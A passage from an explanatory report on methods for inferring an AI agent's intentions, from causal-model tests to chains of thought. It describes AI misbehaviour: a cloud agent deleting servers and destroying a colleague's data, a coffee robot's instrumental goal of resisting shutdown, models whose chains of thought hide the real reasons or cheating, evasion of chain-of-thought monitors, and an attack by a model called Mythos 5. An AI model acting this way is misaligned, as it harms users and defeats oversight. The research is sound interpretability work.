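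The test starts from a "structural causal influence model", written $\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{G}, F, P)$. Here $\mathcal{G}$ is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. It contains a decision $D$, some chance variables, and one or more utility variables $U$ that measure how well things go for the agent. Each variable except the decision gets its value from a function in $F$, which depends on the variables with arrows into that variable. $P$ gives the probabilities of background factors whose causes are not in the graph. A setting $e$ assigns a value to every background factor. The agent's policy $\pi$ maps what the agent observes to a decision. Together, the setting and the policy determine the value of every variable in the model.

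An agent that follows $\pi$ intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables $\mathbf{O}$ in setting $e$ if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ that includes $\mathbf{O}$ and, for each variable $Y$ in it, a set of settings $\mathbf{w}^Y$. The actual setting $e$ is among those chosen for every variable in $\mathbf{O}$.
2. Among the policies that the agent could have followed instead, the reference set $REF(\pi)$, there is a policy $\hat{\pi}$ for which

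$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U \in \mathbf{U}} U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{U \in \mathbf{U}} U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi \mid \mathbf{W}}}\Big].$$

3. No smaller $\mathbf{Y}$, and no smaller set of settings for any variable in it, satisfies this inequality.

The left side is the total utility that the agent expects from the policy it chose, $\pi$. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the probability-weighted average over all settings when the agent follows $\pi$, and $\mathbf{U}$ is the set of the agent's utility variables. The right side is the total utility that the agent would expect from the alternative $\hat{\pi}$ in an altered world. The subscript $\mathbf{Y}_{\pi \mid \mathbf{W}}$ describes the alteration, where $\mathbf{W}$ is the collection of all the sets $\mathbf{w}^Y$. In the settings in $\mathbf{w}^Y$, the variable $Y$ in $\mathbf{Y}$ takes the value it would have had under $\pi$,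 whatever the agent now does. In all other settings, it behaves as usual.

In the cloud case, $\pi$ is "take plan A" and $\hat{\pi}$ is "take plan B". The left side of the inequality is 9. If $\mathbf{Y}$ contains only the saving, the right side is also 9, so the inequality holds. If $\mathbf{Y}$ contains only the data loss, the right side is 6, so the inequality fails.

When the user is asleep, the app counts as watched under every policy. Fixing that outcome therefore changes nothing, so the smallest set of settings excludes this case. More generally, Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is a cause of the outcome in the agent's own causal model. This rules out intending an outcome that the agent believes it cannot influence, which the 2018 definition allowed.

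### Means and instrumental goals

They also prove that the graph alone rules out many intentions. An agent can intend an outcome only if it lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. An arrow runs from the fire to the car, but none runs from the car to anything Bob cares about, so he didn't intend to destroy it. The graph rules out an intention to lose the test data in the same way, except in the version where the provider charges for storing the data, because there an arrow runs from the loss to the saving.

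An outcome can lie on such a path without the agent intending it, because the agent may have chosen its policy for the sake of something on another path. For any graph with such a path, Ward and colleagues can construct functions and probabilities under which the agent does intend the outcome.

The outcomes on these paths include instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as means to something else. A robot built to fetch coffee, for example, has to get the beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before the coffee arrives. If any of these steps were certain to happen without its help, the robot could leave that step out. Under the definition, it therefore intends each of them, even though nobody told it to resist being switched off.

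Tom Everitt, a co-author, had earlier defined an "instrumental control incentive", which exists when the best policies would gain or lose from control over some variable. These incentives can arise on exactly the same paths as intentions. But an incentive is a property of the situation, and an engineer can look for one before any agent has acted, whereas an intention depends on why a particular agent chose its policy.

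### What the modeller has to decide

Both definitions compare the agent's choice with alternatives, and whether an outcome counts as intended can depend on which alternatives are included. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when another job pays the same and would please his parents. If the alternative is not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is the other job, he intended only to impress her, because he would have earned the money anyway.

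We can split the saving on the cloud bill in the same way, into a first 6 and a further 3. The agent intended both parts if we compare its choice with doing nothing, but only the further 3 if we compare it with plan B. These claims don't conflict, because they answer questions with different foils, in Miller's sense. An explanation that cites an intention should therefore name the alternative used for comparison.

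Adding more alternatives can make the verdict worse. Suppose a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally can pay for 5 schools and 4 clinics, or for 2 schools and 5 clinics, with an overhead of 1 either way. He chooses the first programme, which is worth 8 to him. If the 5 schools were guaranteed, the second programme would be worth 9, so the schools pass the test alone and the definition excludes the clinics as superfluous. Yet he seems clearly to have meant to support both, and the definition does say so when doing nothing is the only alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a natural default as the comparison, sometimes along with the option that society regards as moral, and accept that people may disagree about which comparison is right.

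The choice of variables matters as much. In a variant of the trolley problem, someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a loop of track, where it will stop because it hits a man. A model with separate variables for the collision and the man's death implies that the person at the lever intended to hit the man but not to kill him. Under a model with one variable for both, the person intended the death. Similarly, in the cloud case, "the servers are gone" passes the test and "the data is gone" fails it, but if the modeller uses a single variable, "the disks are wiped", the agent intended to wipe the disks, including the data. Anscombe pointed out that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. Here the description depends on the modeller's choice of variables, and the test doesn't determine which variables to use.

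Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner advise choosing variables that match how the agent sees the situation. The single variable is appropriate if the person at the lever can't even imagine hitting the man without killing him. An investigator therefore has to know what the agent believes. Both papers discuss Roderick Chisholm's story of a man who sets out to murder his uncle and is so agitated on the way that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because in his own model of the world the pedestrian and his uncle were different people. Similarly, if the cloud agent had recorded the servers as empty, it cannot have intended to lose data, because its model contained none.

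The agent's utilities are at least as hard to obtain as its beliefs, since a language model has no line of code that lists them. The definitions also assume that the agent chooses well by those utilities. If it chooses plan B because of an arithmetic mistake, although plan A was better by its own utilities, the inequality holds before anyone guarantees anything. The smallest set $\mathbf{Y}$ is then empty, so by the definitions the agent intended nothing by choosing B over A. Yet a person who made this mistake would still have been trying to save money.

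Davidson's climber, whose grip loosens because he is nervous, raises a different difficulty. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended only if the agent had at least two options, and they argue that the climber had no other option at the moment he let go. This gives the right result, that he did not let go intentionally, but the result depends on how many options the modeller decides to include.

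An agent can also have a reason for a choice without acting on that reason. Suppose the agent values savings exactly as the table describes, but took plan A because it always takes the first plan on its list. The inequality still holds, with 9 on both sides, so the agent counts as having intended the saving. The definition relies on how good the options are to the agent, and on the assumption that this determined its choice.

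### From values to behaviour

Ward and colleagues have a second definition that goes some way towards closing this gap. They treat the agent as a "policy oracle" $\Gamma$, which takes any version of the environment and returns the policy that the agent would follow there. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if guaranteeing it changes the policy:

$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \ne \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi \mid \mathbf{W}}}).$$

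The same rule about smallest sets applies. The test doesn't require knowing the agent's utilities. An agent that always takes the first plan on its list fails the test, because it takes plan A no matter what is guaranteed.

The two definitions agree if the agent chooses the best policy in every altered environment and takes the alternative unless another policy is strictly better. The second requirement matters in the cloud case because plans A and B tie at 9 once the saving is guaranteed. An agent that breaks ties in favour of plan A will not switch, even though it wanted only the saving. An experimenter could avoid the tie by letting plan B save 10, the counterfactual that explained the agent's choice at the outset.

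Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural definition to CoinRun, a video game in which other researchers had trained agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for getting the coin. In the standard game the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on this version keeps running to the end even when the researchers put the coin directly in front of it. Guaranteeing the coin doesn't change its policy, so by this definition it did not run to the end in order to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many different places could look just as focused on getting the coin during training, but it does change course when the coin is directly in front of it, so it intended to get the coin.

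For the first agent, Ward and colleagues show only that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own. It could still be part of a larger set of outcomes that the agent intended, and they say that checking every such set is infeasible in practice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had expected the general search to be intractable, but pointed out that it becomes manageable if only a few outcomes matter to the agent.

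Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, by editing the prompt so that an outcome was already guaranteed. A user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 tells him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the prompt adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin, unless he is allergic. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 gave its first answer in order to get him to seek help.

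In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already mentioned a banana, but carried on when the user had mentioned an apple. The apple served as a control, showing that naming any fruit was not enough to end the hints. They then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" first and moved on to "banana" once the user had said it, as an agent pursuing an instrumental goal should.

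These demonstrations use one exchange for each condition, and GPT-4's replies can vary with small changes in wording. Ward and colleagues generously count any reply with a different meaning as a change of policy. A thermostat's output also changes when the outcome is guaranteed, since it stops heating if somebody else keeps the room warm, but its rule, "heat when cold", stays the same. GPT-4's trained parameters also stay the same when the prompt mentions an ambulance. If a different output is enough to show intention, the thermostat intends to warm the room, but if the rule has to change, it is unclear whether GPT-4 passes. Ward and colleagues acknowledge uncertainty about how well terms like "agent" and "policy" fit language models.

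In one of Ward and colleagues' cases, the test seems to give the wrong answer. A user asks GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it does. When the user adds that he already knows how to make C-4, it refuses. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Chisholm's driver did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised them from the start, and the new sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. In that case, teaching him may have been intentional.

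Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. The same could happen with the cloud agent, because a message that the technician will wipe the data tonight guarantees the loss but also draws attention to the data. If the agent then switches to plan B, it may have wanted the data gone, or it may only now have noticed that there was data to lose. The firm could tell these explanations apart by running the agent again with a message that mentions the data but doesn't say that anyone will wipe it.

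### Preventing the outcome instead

Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, object to treating an intention as one more variable in a causal model. Suppose a room's temperature influences an agent's intention, the intention leads the agent to switch on the heater, and the heater changes the temperature. The arrows then form a loop, which standard causal models forbid. This objection hardly applies to Ward and colleagues, whose graphs have no loops and no variable for the intention. Compagno and Zennaro also object that such models represent the agent as one more mechanism, and so no longer distinguish what the system does on its own from what somebody does to it.

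Their alternative joins two copies of the causal model, one in which the agent does nothing and one in which it acts. They write the agent's action as $do^\star(X^\star = f(y))$, where $X$ is the variable that the agent controls and $y$ is the value that its goal variable would have without the action. The rule $f$ that sets $X$ from $y$ doesn't have to be the best rule or even a sensible one, so an agent that makes mistakes in arithmetic can still have intentions.

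Compagno and Zennaro find an agent's goal by intervening on each effect of its action and checking whether the action changes. For example, smoking causes both pleasure and tar deposits in the lungs. If people would quit if smoking brought no pleasure, but would continue if it left no tar, they smoke for the pleasure. Compagno and Zennaro support the method with simulated data from simple examples. It assumes that the agent knows the true causal structure, that background conditions stay the same while it acts, and that it has a single goal variable. For agents with imperfect knowledge, they point to Halpern and Friedenberg's *Intents in Actions* (2025), which takes the agent's beliefs into account.

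In the smoking example the experimenter prevents an effect, whereas in the guarantee test the effect happens regardless. For the cloud agent that cares only about the saving, the two procedures give the same result. If deleting the servers saved nothing, plan B would win 6 to 0. If the colleague had a backup, so that deleting the servers destroyed nothing, plan A would still win 9 to 6.

The two tests give different results for the agent that likes losing the data a little. The guarantee test counts the loss as intended, because plan B matches plan A only when both outcomes are certain. With a backup in place, however, the agent would still choose plan A, by 9 to 6, so by the prevention test it did not delete the servers to destroy the data. The prevention test's result seems closer to how people would describe a preference too weak to affect the choice. But preventing one effect at a time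 gives the wrong result for Louis and his bomb. He would still go ahead if either victim were safe, so the test would count neither death as intended.

Neither test measures how much a reason influenced the choice. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes an "intention quotient" for agents that act under uncertainty. It gives a number instead of a yes or no, and Cano Córdoba uses it to review runs in which an autonomous system caused harm. The most useful fact for the firm may be that a backup would have saved the colleague's data without changing what the agent did.

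## Inferring intentions from observed behaviour

To apply the guarantee test, someone must either know the agent's utilities or rerun the agent in altered surroundings. Investigators often have less to work with, perhaps only a record of what the agent did and a rough idea of what else it could have done. Several methods try to estimate an agent's intentions from such evidence, but they share the difficulty that the same behaviour fits many goals, depending on how good the agent is at reaching them.

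### How likely the agent made the outcome

Nobody can read a learned policy's intentions from its code, so *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) compares the agent with others that could have been in its place. If the agent acted much as one trying to bring about the outcome would have, the paper counts that as evidence of intent.

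Their method starts from a model of the world known as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions open to the agent, and the probability of each next state after each action. The investigator adds the agent's policy $\pi$ and marks the states that make up the outcome in question, such as every state in which a car hits a pedestrian. Software then calculates $P_\pi(s)$, the probability that the agent reaches the outcome from state $s$ if it follows its policy. It also finds the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve from there, $P_{\max}(s)$ and $P_{\min}(s)$. The intention quotient is

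$$\rho_\pi(s) = \frac{P_\pi(s) - P_{\min}(s)}{P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s)}.$$

Suppose the lowest achievable probability of the outcome is 0.1, the highest is 0.9, and the agent's policy gives 0.8. The quotient is $(0.8 - 0.1)/(0.9 - 0.1) = 0.875$. It is 1 when the agent's policy makes the outcome as likely as any policy could, and 0 when it makes the outcome as unlikely as any policy could. In their main example, the researchers treat 0.75 or more as evidence of intentional behaviour, 0.25 or less as evidence against it, and anything in between as undecided.

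The denominator, here 0.8, measures how much difference the agent could have made. They call it the scope of agency (Cano Córdoba later calls it "agency"). If the lowest probability is 0.50, the highest is 0.52, and the agent's policy gives 0.52, the quotient is 1, even though the agent could have changed the probability by only two percentage points. A small mistake in the model of the world could turn that 1 into a 0, and an agent that never considered the outcome could easily have ended up at the top of such a narrow range.

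For a whole run, the researchers average the quotients, weighting each by the agent's scope, or influence, at that moment. Suppose a run has two moments, one with a quotient of 0.875 and a scope of 0.8, the other with a quotient of 0.2 and a scope of 0.1. The weighted average is $(0.8 \times 0.875 + 0.1 \times 0.2)/0.9 = 0.8$, which is above the threshold. But the average scope is only 0.45, below the 0.5 the researchers require before drawing any conclusion.

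They tried the method on a simulated street with about 120,000 states. A car hits a pedestrian at a crossing, where a parked truck blocks the view and the road is slippery. The car's quotient was 0.73 and its scope 0.18, so the result was inconclusive. They then varied how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. Over the original scenario and 20 variants, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope about 0.50, just enough to count as evidence that the car acted to hit the pedestrian. They also tested two other driving policies. One ended with a quotient of 0.14, which is evidence against such an intention. The other stayed near 0.53 after 100 scenarios, and the result remained inconclusive.

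As with the guarantee test, the result depends on which alternatives the investigator allows. A car that never moves will not hit anyone, so including it would lower $P_{\min}$ and make every ordinary driver look more intent on a collision. The researchers left out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

The quotient can also fail to distinguish side effects from intended effects. Plan A destroys the colleague's test data for certain and plan B never does, so the cloud agent's quotient for destroying the data is 1, with the widest possible scope. Its quotient for saving $9,000 is also 1. By the guarantee test, though, an agent that cares only about the bill intended the saving but not the data loss. Varying the scenario can separate the two. If deleting the servers saved nothing, this agent would keep them, and its quotient for destroying the data would fall to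 0. But if half the scenarios were like this, the average would be 0.5, which the method treats as too little evidence either way. An investigator would learn more from seeing which scenarios changed the agent's choice than from the average.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues stress that the method leaves out what the agent believes. A car that mistook the pedestrian for a shadow could score just as high as one that recognised a person. This is one reason they claim only incomplete evidence of intention.

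### Policy graphs

Computing the quotient requires a correct model of the world and the agent's policy in a form that software can search. For many agents, neither is available. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs only recordings of the agent at work, which it uses to build a graph of how the agent usually acts.

The observer first chooses a short vocabulary for describing situations. In a cooking game, the vocabulary might include what the agent is holding and whether the pot is empty. A program uses this vocabulary to translate every recorded moment into a simplified state, then counts how often the agent took each action in each state and what happened next. These counts are used to build a policy graph, a network in which the points are states and the arrows show the observed probabilities of moving between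 them.

The results depend heavily on the vocabulary used to describe states. If it is too coarse, it lumps together situations that the agent treats differently. For instance, if the vocabulary omits whether a server has an owner's name, the graph can't show that the cloud agent spares servers that have one. If the vocabulary is too fine, most states appear only once or twice, which is too few for reliable counts. One check is to build a copy of the agent that chooses actions at random, with the frequencies in the graph, and compare its performance with the original's. If the copy performs much worse, this suggests that the vocabulary omits something the agent responds to. If it performs much better, the graph may describe a different policy.

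The observer next guesses what the agent might want. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues define a desire $d$ as a set of states $S_d$ together with an action $a_d$ that would fulfil the desire there. The desire to deliver soup, for example, consists of the states in which the agent holds soup and faces the serving counter, plus the action of handing it over. The intention value $I_d(s)$ is the probability that the agent, starting from state $s$, will get to one of those states and take that action:

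$$I_d(s) = \sum_{\text{paths from } s \text{ to } S_d} P(\text{path}) \times P(a_d \mid \text{last state of the path}).$$

An agent can revisit states, so the number of paths may be infinite. The program therefore works backwards from the states in $S_d$, passing probability to the states that lead to them, and stops when the amounts passed become negligible.

Suppose the firm has recorded many runs of its cloud agent. After listing the idle servers, the agent prepares a delete command straight away in 60% of runs and looks up the owners in the other 40%. Of the runs in which it looks up the owners, a quarter go on to prepare the command. Once the command is ready, the agent sends it 90% of the time. The intention value for deleting the servers, at the moment when the agent has just listed them, is

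$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.63.$$

The observer also sets a commitment threshold, the lowest value at which she is willing to say that the agent intends something. If the threshold is 0.5, the answer to "What does the agent intend to do?" is "delete the servers". To answer "Why did it prepare the command?", the program compares the intention value before and after the action. Here the value rises from 0.63 to 0.9, so the agent prepared the command in order to delete the servers. An action that raises the value only with luck, like buying a lottery ticket, counts as a gamble, and the program reports the chance that it succeeds. The program answers "How does it plan to do it?" with either the most promising route through the graph or a sample of routes that includes failures.

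A user might also ask why the agent did *not* write to the colleague. They can answer this from the graph only indirectly, by comparing how well each action would have served the agent's desires, and they can't answer it at all if no recorded run contains such a message. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say that such questions need a causal model as well as counts.

### What the graphs showed in a kitchen and on the road

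The main tests use Overcooked, a video game in which two agents share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fill a dish and deliver it. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) uses two kitchen layouts and graphs built from 1,500 games. The researchers guessed that agents might want to start a pot, add onions to a started pot, or deliver soup, which was the only one of the three that had earned a reward in training.

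Each graph is assessed on interpretability and reliability. Interpretability is the share of time in which the graph attributes some intention to the agent, so that a "why" question may be answerable. Reliability is the probability that the agent fulfils an intention once the graph has attributed it. Raising the commitment threshold makes the attributions more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained. Setting it very low gives an explanation for nearly all behaviour, but many of those explanations will be wrong.

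In the smaller kitchen, with a threshold of 0.5, the measures showed that one agent cooked and the other served, although nobody had assigned these roles. In the other kitchen, a counter separated the two agents. No intentions were found for the agents on the left because they could reach neither the pot nor the serving area. Their job was to pass onions and dishes across the counter, and none of the guessed desires covered that. So "no intention" in a policy graph can mean that the observer has not thought of the right desire.

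In one worked example, an agent holds a dish in front of a finished pot. Its intention value for delivering soup is 0.505, only just over the threshold, even though delivery is a few steps away. Further into the graph, the researchers found that the agent's partner, trained to imitate human players, often picks up a dish too early and then can't do anything else until it has used the dish, so about half the time the first agent leaves the soup for its partner to serve. Judged by the intention value alone, the first agent would have seemed only weakly interested in delivering soup.

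Researchers have also applied policy graphs to recordings of real traffic, for example in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025). According to Montese's summary in *Explaining Agent Intentions* (2026), the guessed desires included stopping at stop signs and letting pedestrians cross. Researchers could then use the graphs to explain a particular stop by the desire it served and to identify misconduct, such as ignoring a stop sign.

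Nobody has yet tested whether these explanations help the people who receive them. The reliability measure shows that the agent usually went on to do what the observer predicted, but not that the attributed intention was the agent's reason for acting. On Dennett's view, being predictable in this way may be most of what it means to have an intention, but a critic who thinks an intention must be a state inside the agent will regard the attribution as only a prediction.

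### Agents that want several things

Montese points out that an intention value mixes how strongly an agent pursues something with how easy it is to get. In the divided kitchen, one of the agents by the pot spent about 80% of its time waiting for onions. Its intention values were low while it waited because it had nothing to cook, regardless of what it wanted.

Her remedy, still in progress, is a second number called the potential intention. This is the highest intention value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil that one desire. In the cloud example, if a delete command always works, the potential intention is 1, so a value of 0.63 means that the agent often holds back from something it could do. If the firm's permissions blocked the command 37% of the time, an agent set on deletion would have both an intention value and a potential intention of 0.63. The potential intention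 resembles $P_{\max}$ in the intention quotient, but it comes from observed behaviour, so it may be too low if the agent never tried the best route.

Montese wants to use the comparison to work out an agent's priorities. Most methods for explaining behaviour by goals assume that the agent has one goal, or several that don't affect each other. In her example, a self-driving car is changing lanes and brakes when another vehicle cuts in. The explanation should be that the car was trying both to change lanes and to stay safe, and gave up the lane change when it could no longer do both. She plans to map which desires are independent, which help each other and which conflict. She has described the programme but not yet published results.

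For the cloud agent, such a map might be more useful than any single intention value. It could show that the agent aimed both to save money and to keep data intact in earlier runs, and gave up the data only when more than $2,000 was at stake. The firm would then know much more about the deletion than if it knew only that the agent intended to save money.

### Scoring how intentional a system is

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, ask how much a system behaves like something that has intentions, without trying to find out which ones it has. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives a system from 0 to 4 points on each of five scales:

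- purpose, meaning behaviour organised around a stable objective
- foresight, meaning anticipation of later consequences
- volition, meaning action that the system starts itself, beyond following prompts
- temporal commitment, meaning persistence over time and through interruptions
- coherence, meaning that its steps and explanations fit together as means to an end

The overall score is the plain average, which places the system on one of five levels, from level 0 (scores below 1) to level 4 (scores of 3.6 or more). The levels serve a legal and practical purpose. When a system starts many of its own actions, harm may come from a chain of steps that no person chose, and courts may struggle to say who is at fault. Chiappetta and Mahari propose that human oversight should increase with the level. They also argue that designers can lower the level, for example by limiting a system's memory or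 requiring approval before it acts.

Chiappetta and Mahari's proposed test would score a system on how it behaves in planning tasks, in work with tools and in tests that interrupt it, relying partly on human raters to judge that behaviour. They say it is "not a validated benchmark". Their one example, an imaginary assistant that drafts contracts, scores about 3.0, but they have scored no real system and don't yet know whether different raters would agree. They also warn that a system might fake intentional behaviour during the evaluation.

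Averaging hides differences that matter for oversight. A system that scores 3 on every scale averages 3.0, and so does one that scores 4 for purpose, volition and commitment, 3 for coherence and 0 for foresight. The second would pursue its objective persistently without foreseeing the consequences, which is roughly the complaint about the cloud agent. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend looking at the separate scales when choosing restrictions, but even a full profile would not show whether the agent deleted the servers to save money or to destroy the data.

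### Opposite goals, same behaviour

Anyone who infers a goal from behaviour has to assume something about how the agent turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove how much rests on that assumption. They were concerned with machines that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the proof applies to any agent's policy. They split the agent into a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each state, and a planner $p$, which turns the scores into a policy: $p(R) = \pi$. The observer sees only $\pi$. Here are two agents that both take plan A:

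- It wants to save as much as possible and takes the plan with the highest score: 9 for A, 6 for B.
- It wants to save as little as possible and takes the plan with the lowest score: −9 for A, −6 for B.

For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. If we reverse every score the reward function gives and have the planner reverse them back, the behaviour stays the same. A planner can also produce $\pi$ whatever the scores are, in which case the agent has no preferences at all.

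More observation doesn't solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve it either. They measure simplicity as the length of the shortest program that describes the pair, and reversing two signs takes only a few extra symbols, so a money-waster that always chooses badly is nearly as simple as a money-saver that chooses well. The agent with no preferences is among the simplest of all. For human beings, they think the true account is likely to be more complicated than these strange ones, because it has to describe our many particular biases. This last claim is a conjecture they support with argument, and the whole result depends on using a programming language that wasn't designed to favour the true account.

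They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which she can't get from the behaviour itself. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and where others go wrong. Methods for inferring the intentions of AI agents need them too. The intention quotient treats nearly optimal steps towards an outcome as evidence of intending it, so it assumes that the agent is competent. An incompetent driver who does everything wrong while trying to avoid the pedestrian would get a high score for intending to hit them.

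How worrying this is depends on what an intention is. On Dennett's view, a desire to waste money is not a serious rival explanation for an agent that always saves it, because nothing about the agent would count as wanting to waste money. If intentions are instead inner states that cause behaviour, an agent could want to waste money and still always save it. This is unlikely, but only evidence from inside the system could rule it out.

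Investigators often have to decide whether an agent didn't care about something or failed to take it into account, but they seldom have to choose between a goal and its exact opposite. For example, the cloud agent never checked who owned the test data, and two explanations fit the whole record. It may have been indifferent to the colleague's work, or it may have cared about it in general but failed to realise that anyone was using the servers.

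The firm can try to separate them by telling the agent whose data it is and running it again, as long as the message informs the agent without giving it a new goal. Changing the agent's surroundings can't rule out the backwards agent, because it behaves like the sensible one in every situation. But if the observer assumes the agent is roughly competent, such changes can rule out many ordinary rival explanations, as the guarantee test does.

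### Applying the methods to language models

None of these publications reports a trial on an agent built on a language model. Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested simulated cars. Policy graphs have been used to explain game-playing agents and recorded driving, and the Functional Intentionality Test has not yet been used to score anything. Ward and colleagues did try their version of the guarantee test on GPT-4, in short exchanges.

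One obstacle is the number of states. Two games of Overcooked often pass through the same simplified state, but two runs of a coding agent may never contain the same text. The graphs also assume that what happens next depends only on the current state, whereas a language model may respond to a sentence it read forty steps earlier. An observer can include this history in the description of the state, but each state then becomes even rarer. Montese raises a different worry, that explanations by purpose may be unreliable for models trained to predict the next word. This worry is about how to interpret the attributed intentions, since the counting works the same way however the agent picks its actions.

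The firm could still use parts of the intention quotient. It could rerun the agent 100 times from just before the choice and count the runs in which it destroys the data. If there are 80, $P_\pi$ is about 0.8. To roughly estimate the highest and lowest probabilities, it could run the same model with orders to destroy the data above all else, and then with orders to protect it above all else. The range between them would be too narrow if the model refused an order or carried it out badly. But if the data survived in only a few runs even with orders to protect it, the original deletion would be weak evidence of intention, and the firm would have good reason to check the account's settings.

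## Whether an agent's stated reasons are the ones it acted on

Unlike a simulated car, an agent built on a language model states reasons throughout a run. It usually writes a chain of thought, which is text the model writes to itself before it acts, and it will answer questions afterwards. Suppose the cloud agent's chain of thought contains the sentence "Nobody uses these servers, so deleting them is safe." If that is why it deleted them, the firm has its explanation. But an agent can have a reason without acting on it, and a language model can write down a reason that had no effect on what it did.

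If the belief that nobody used the servers was the reason, changing the belief should change the action. To test this, the firm can rerun the agent from just before the deletion, 100 times as things were and 100 times with an added log entry showing that the colleague opened her test data yesterday. The influence of the belief on the deletion $D$ is roughly

$$P(D \mid \text{no sign of use}) - P(D \mid \text{recent use}).$$

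If the agent deletes the servers in 80 of 100 runs without the entry and in 10 of 100 with it, the difference is 0.7, and the stated reason looks genuine. If it deletes them in 80 runs either way, it may have overlooked the entry, so that its belief never changed, or the deletion may not have depended on the belief. The firm can find out which by stopping some of the runs and asking the agent whether anyone uses the servers. Even if the belief did change, a difference of zero shows only that the belief wasn't needed for the deletion, since the agent may have had another sufficient reason.

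An agent's chain of thought and its later answers about why it acted are different kinds of evidence. A model reads its own chain of thought as it produces each word, so a sentence there can influence the action that follows. An answer given after the run can't have influenced the action, and it can be right only if the model has some access to what went on inside it or guesses well from the record of the run.

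### Earlier experiments on people and models

Psychologists have found the same problem in people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe what caused their choices, so they work out an answer from common ideas about why people choose things. Such an answer will often be correct, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the person observed the cause.

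*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude by showing them a few worked multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A), then asking a new question. Biases of this kind lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 sets of tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias. The others gave reasons from the subject matter. One model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. When the bias favoured "implausible", its explanation was that the eighteen was probably a yard line in American football.

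Those models wrote out their steps only because they were prompted to. By 2025, developers were training "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, and Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

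A model's explanation of what it did can be wrong even when it has no reason to hide anything. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing out any working, which may be why the models didn't mention the hints. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind used hints too complicated to exploit without written working. The models then wrote the working down, where a reader could see it. This suggests that an agent carrying out a long attack will leave its planning in its chain of thought. A remark that the attack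 is acceptable is weaker evidence, because the model can take the next step without writing it.

Training can also make chains of thought less informative. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it. Developers therefore try to keep chains of thought away from the reward. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, affecting Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos (an earlier model than the Mythos 5 of the July incident).

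### What Mythos 5 wrote during the attack

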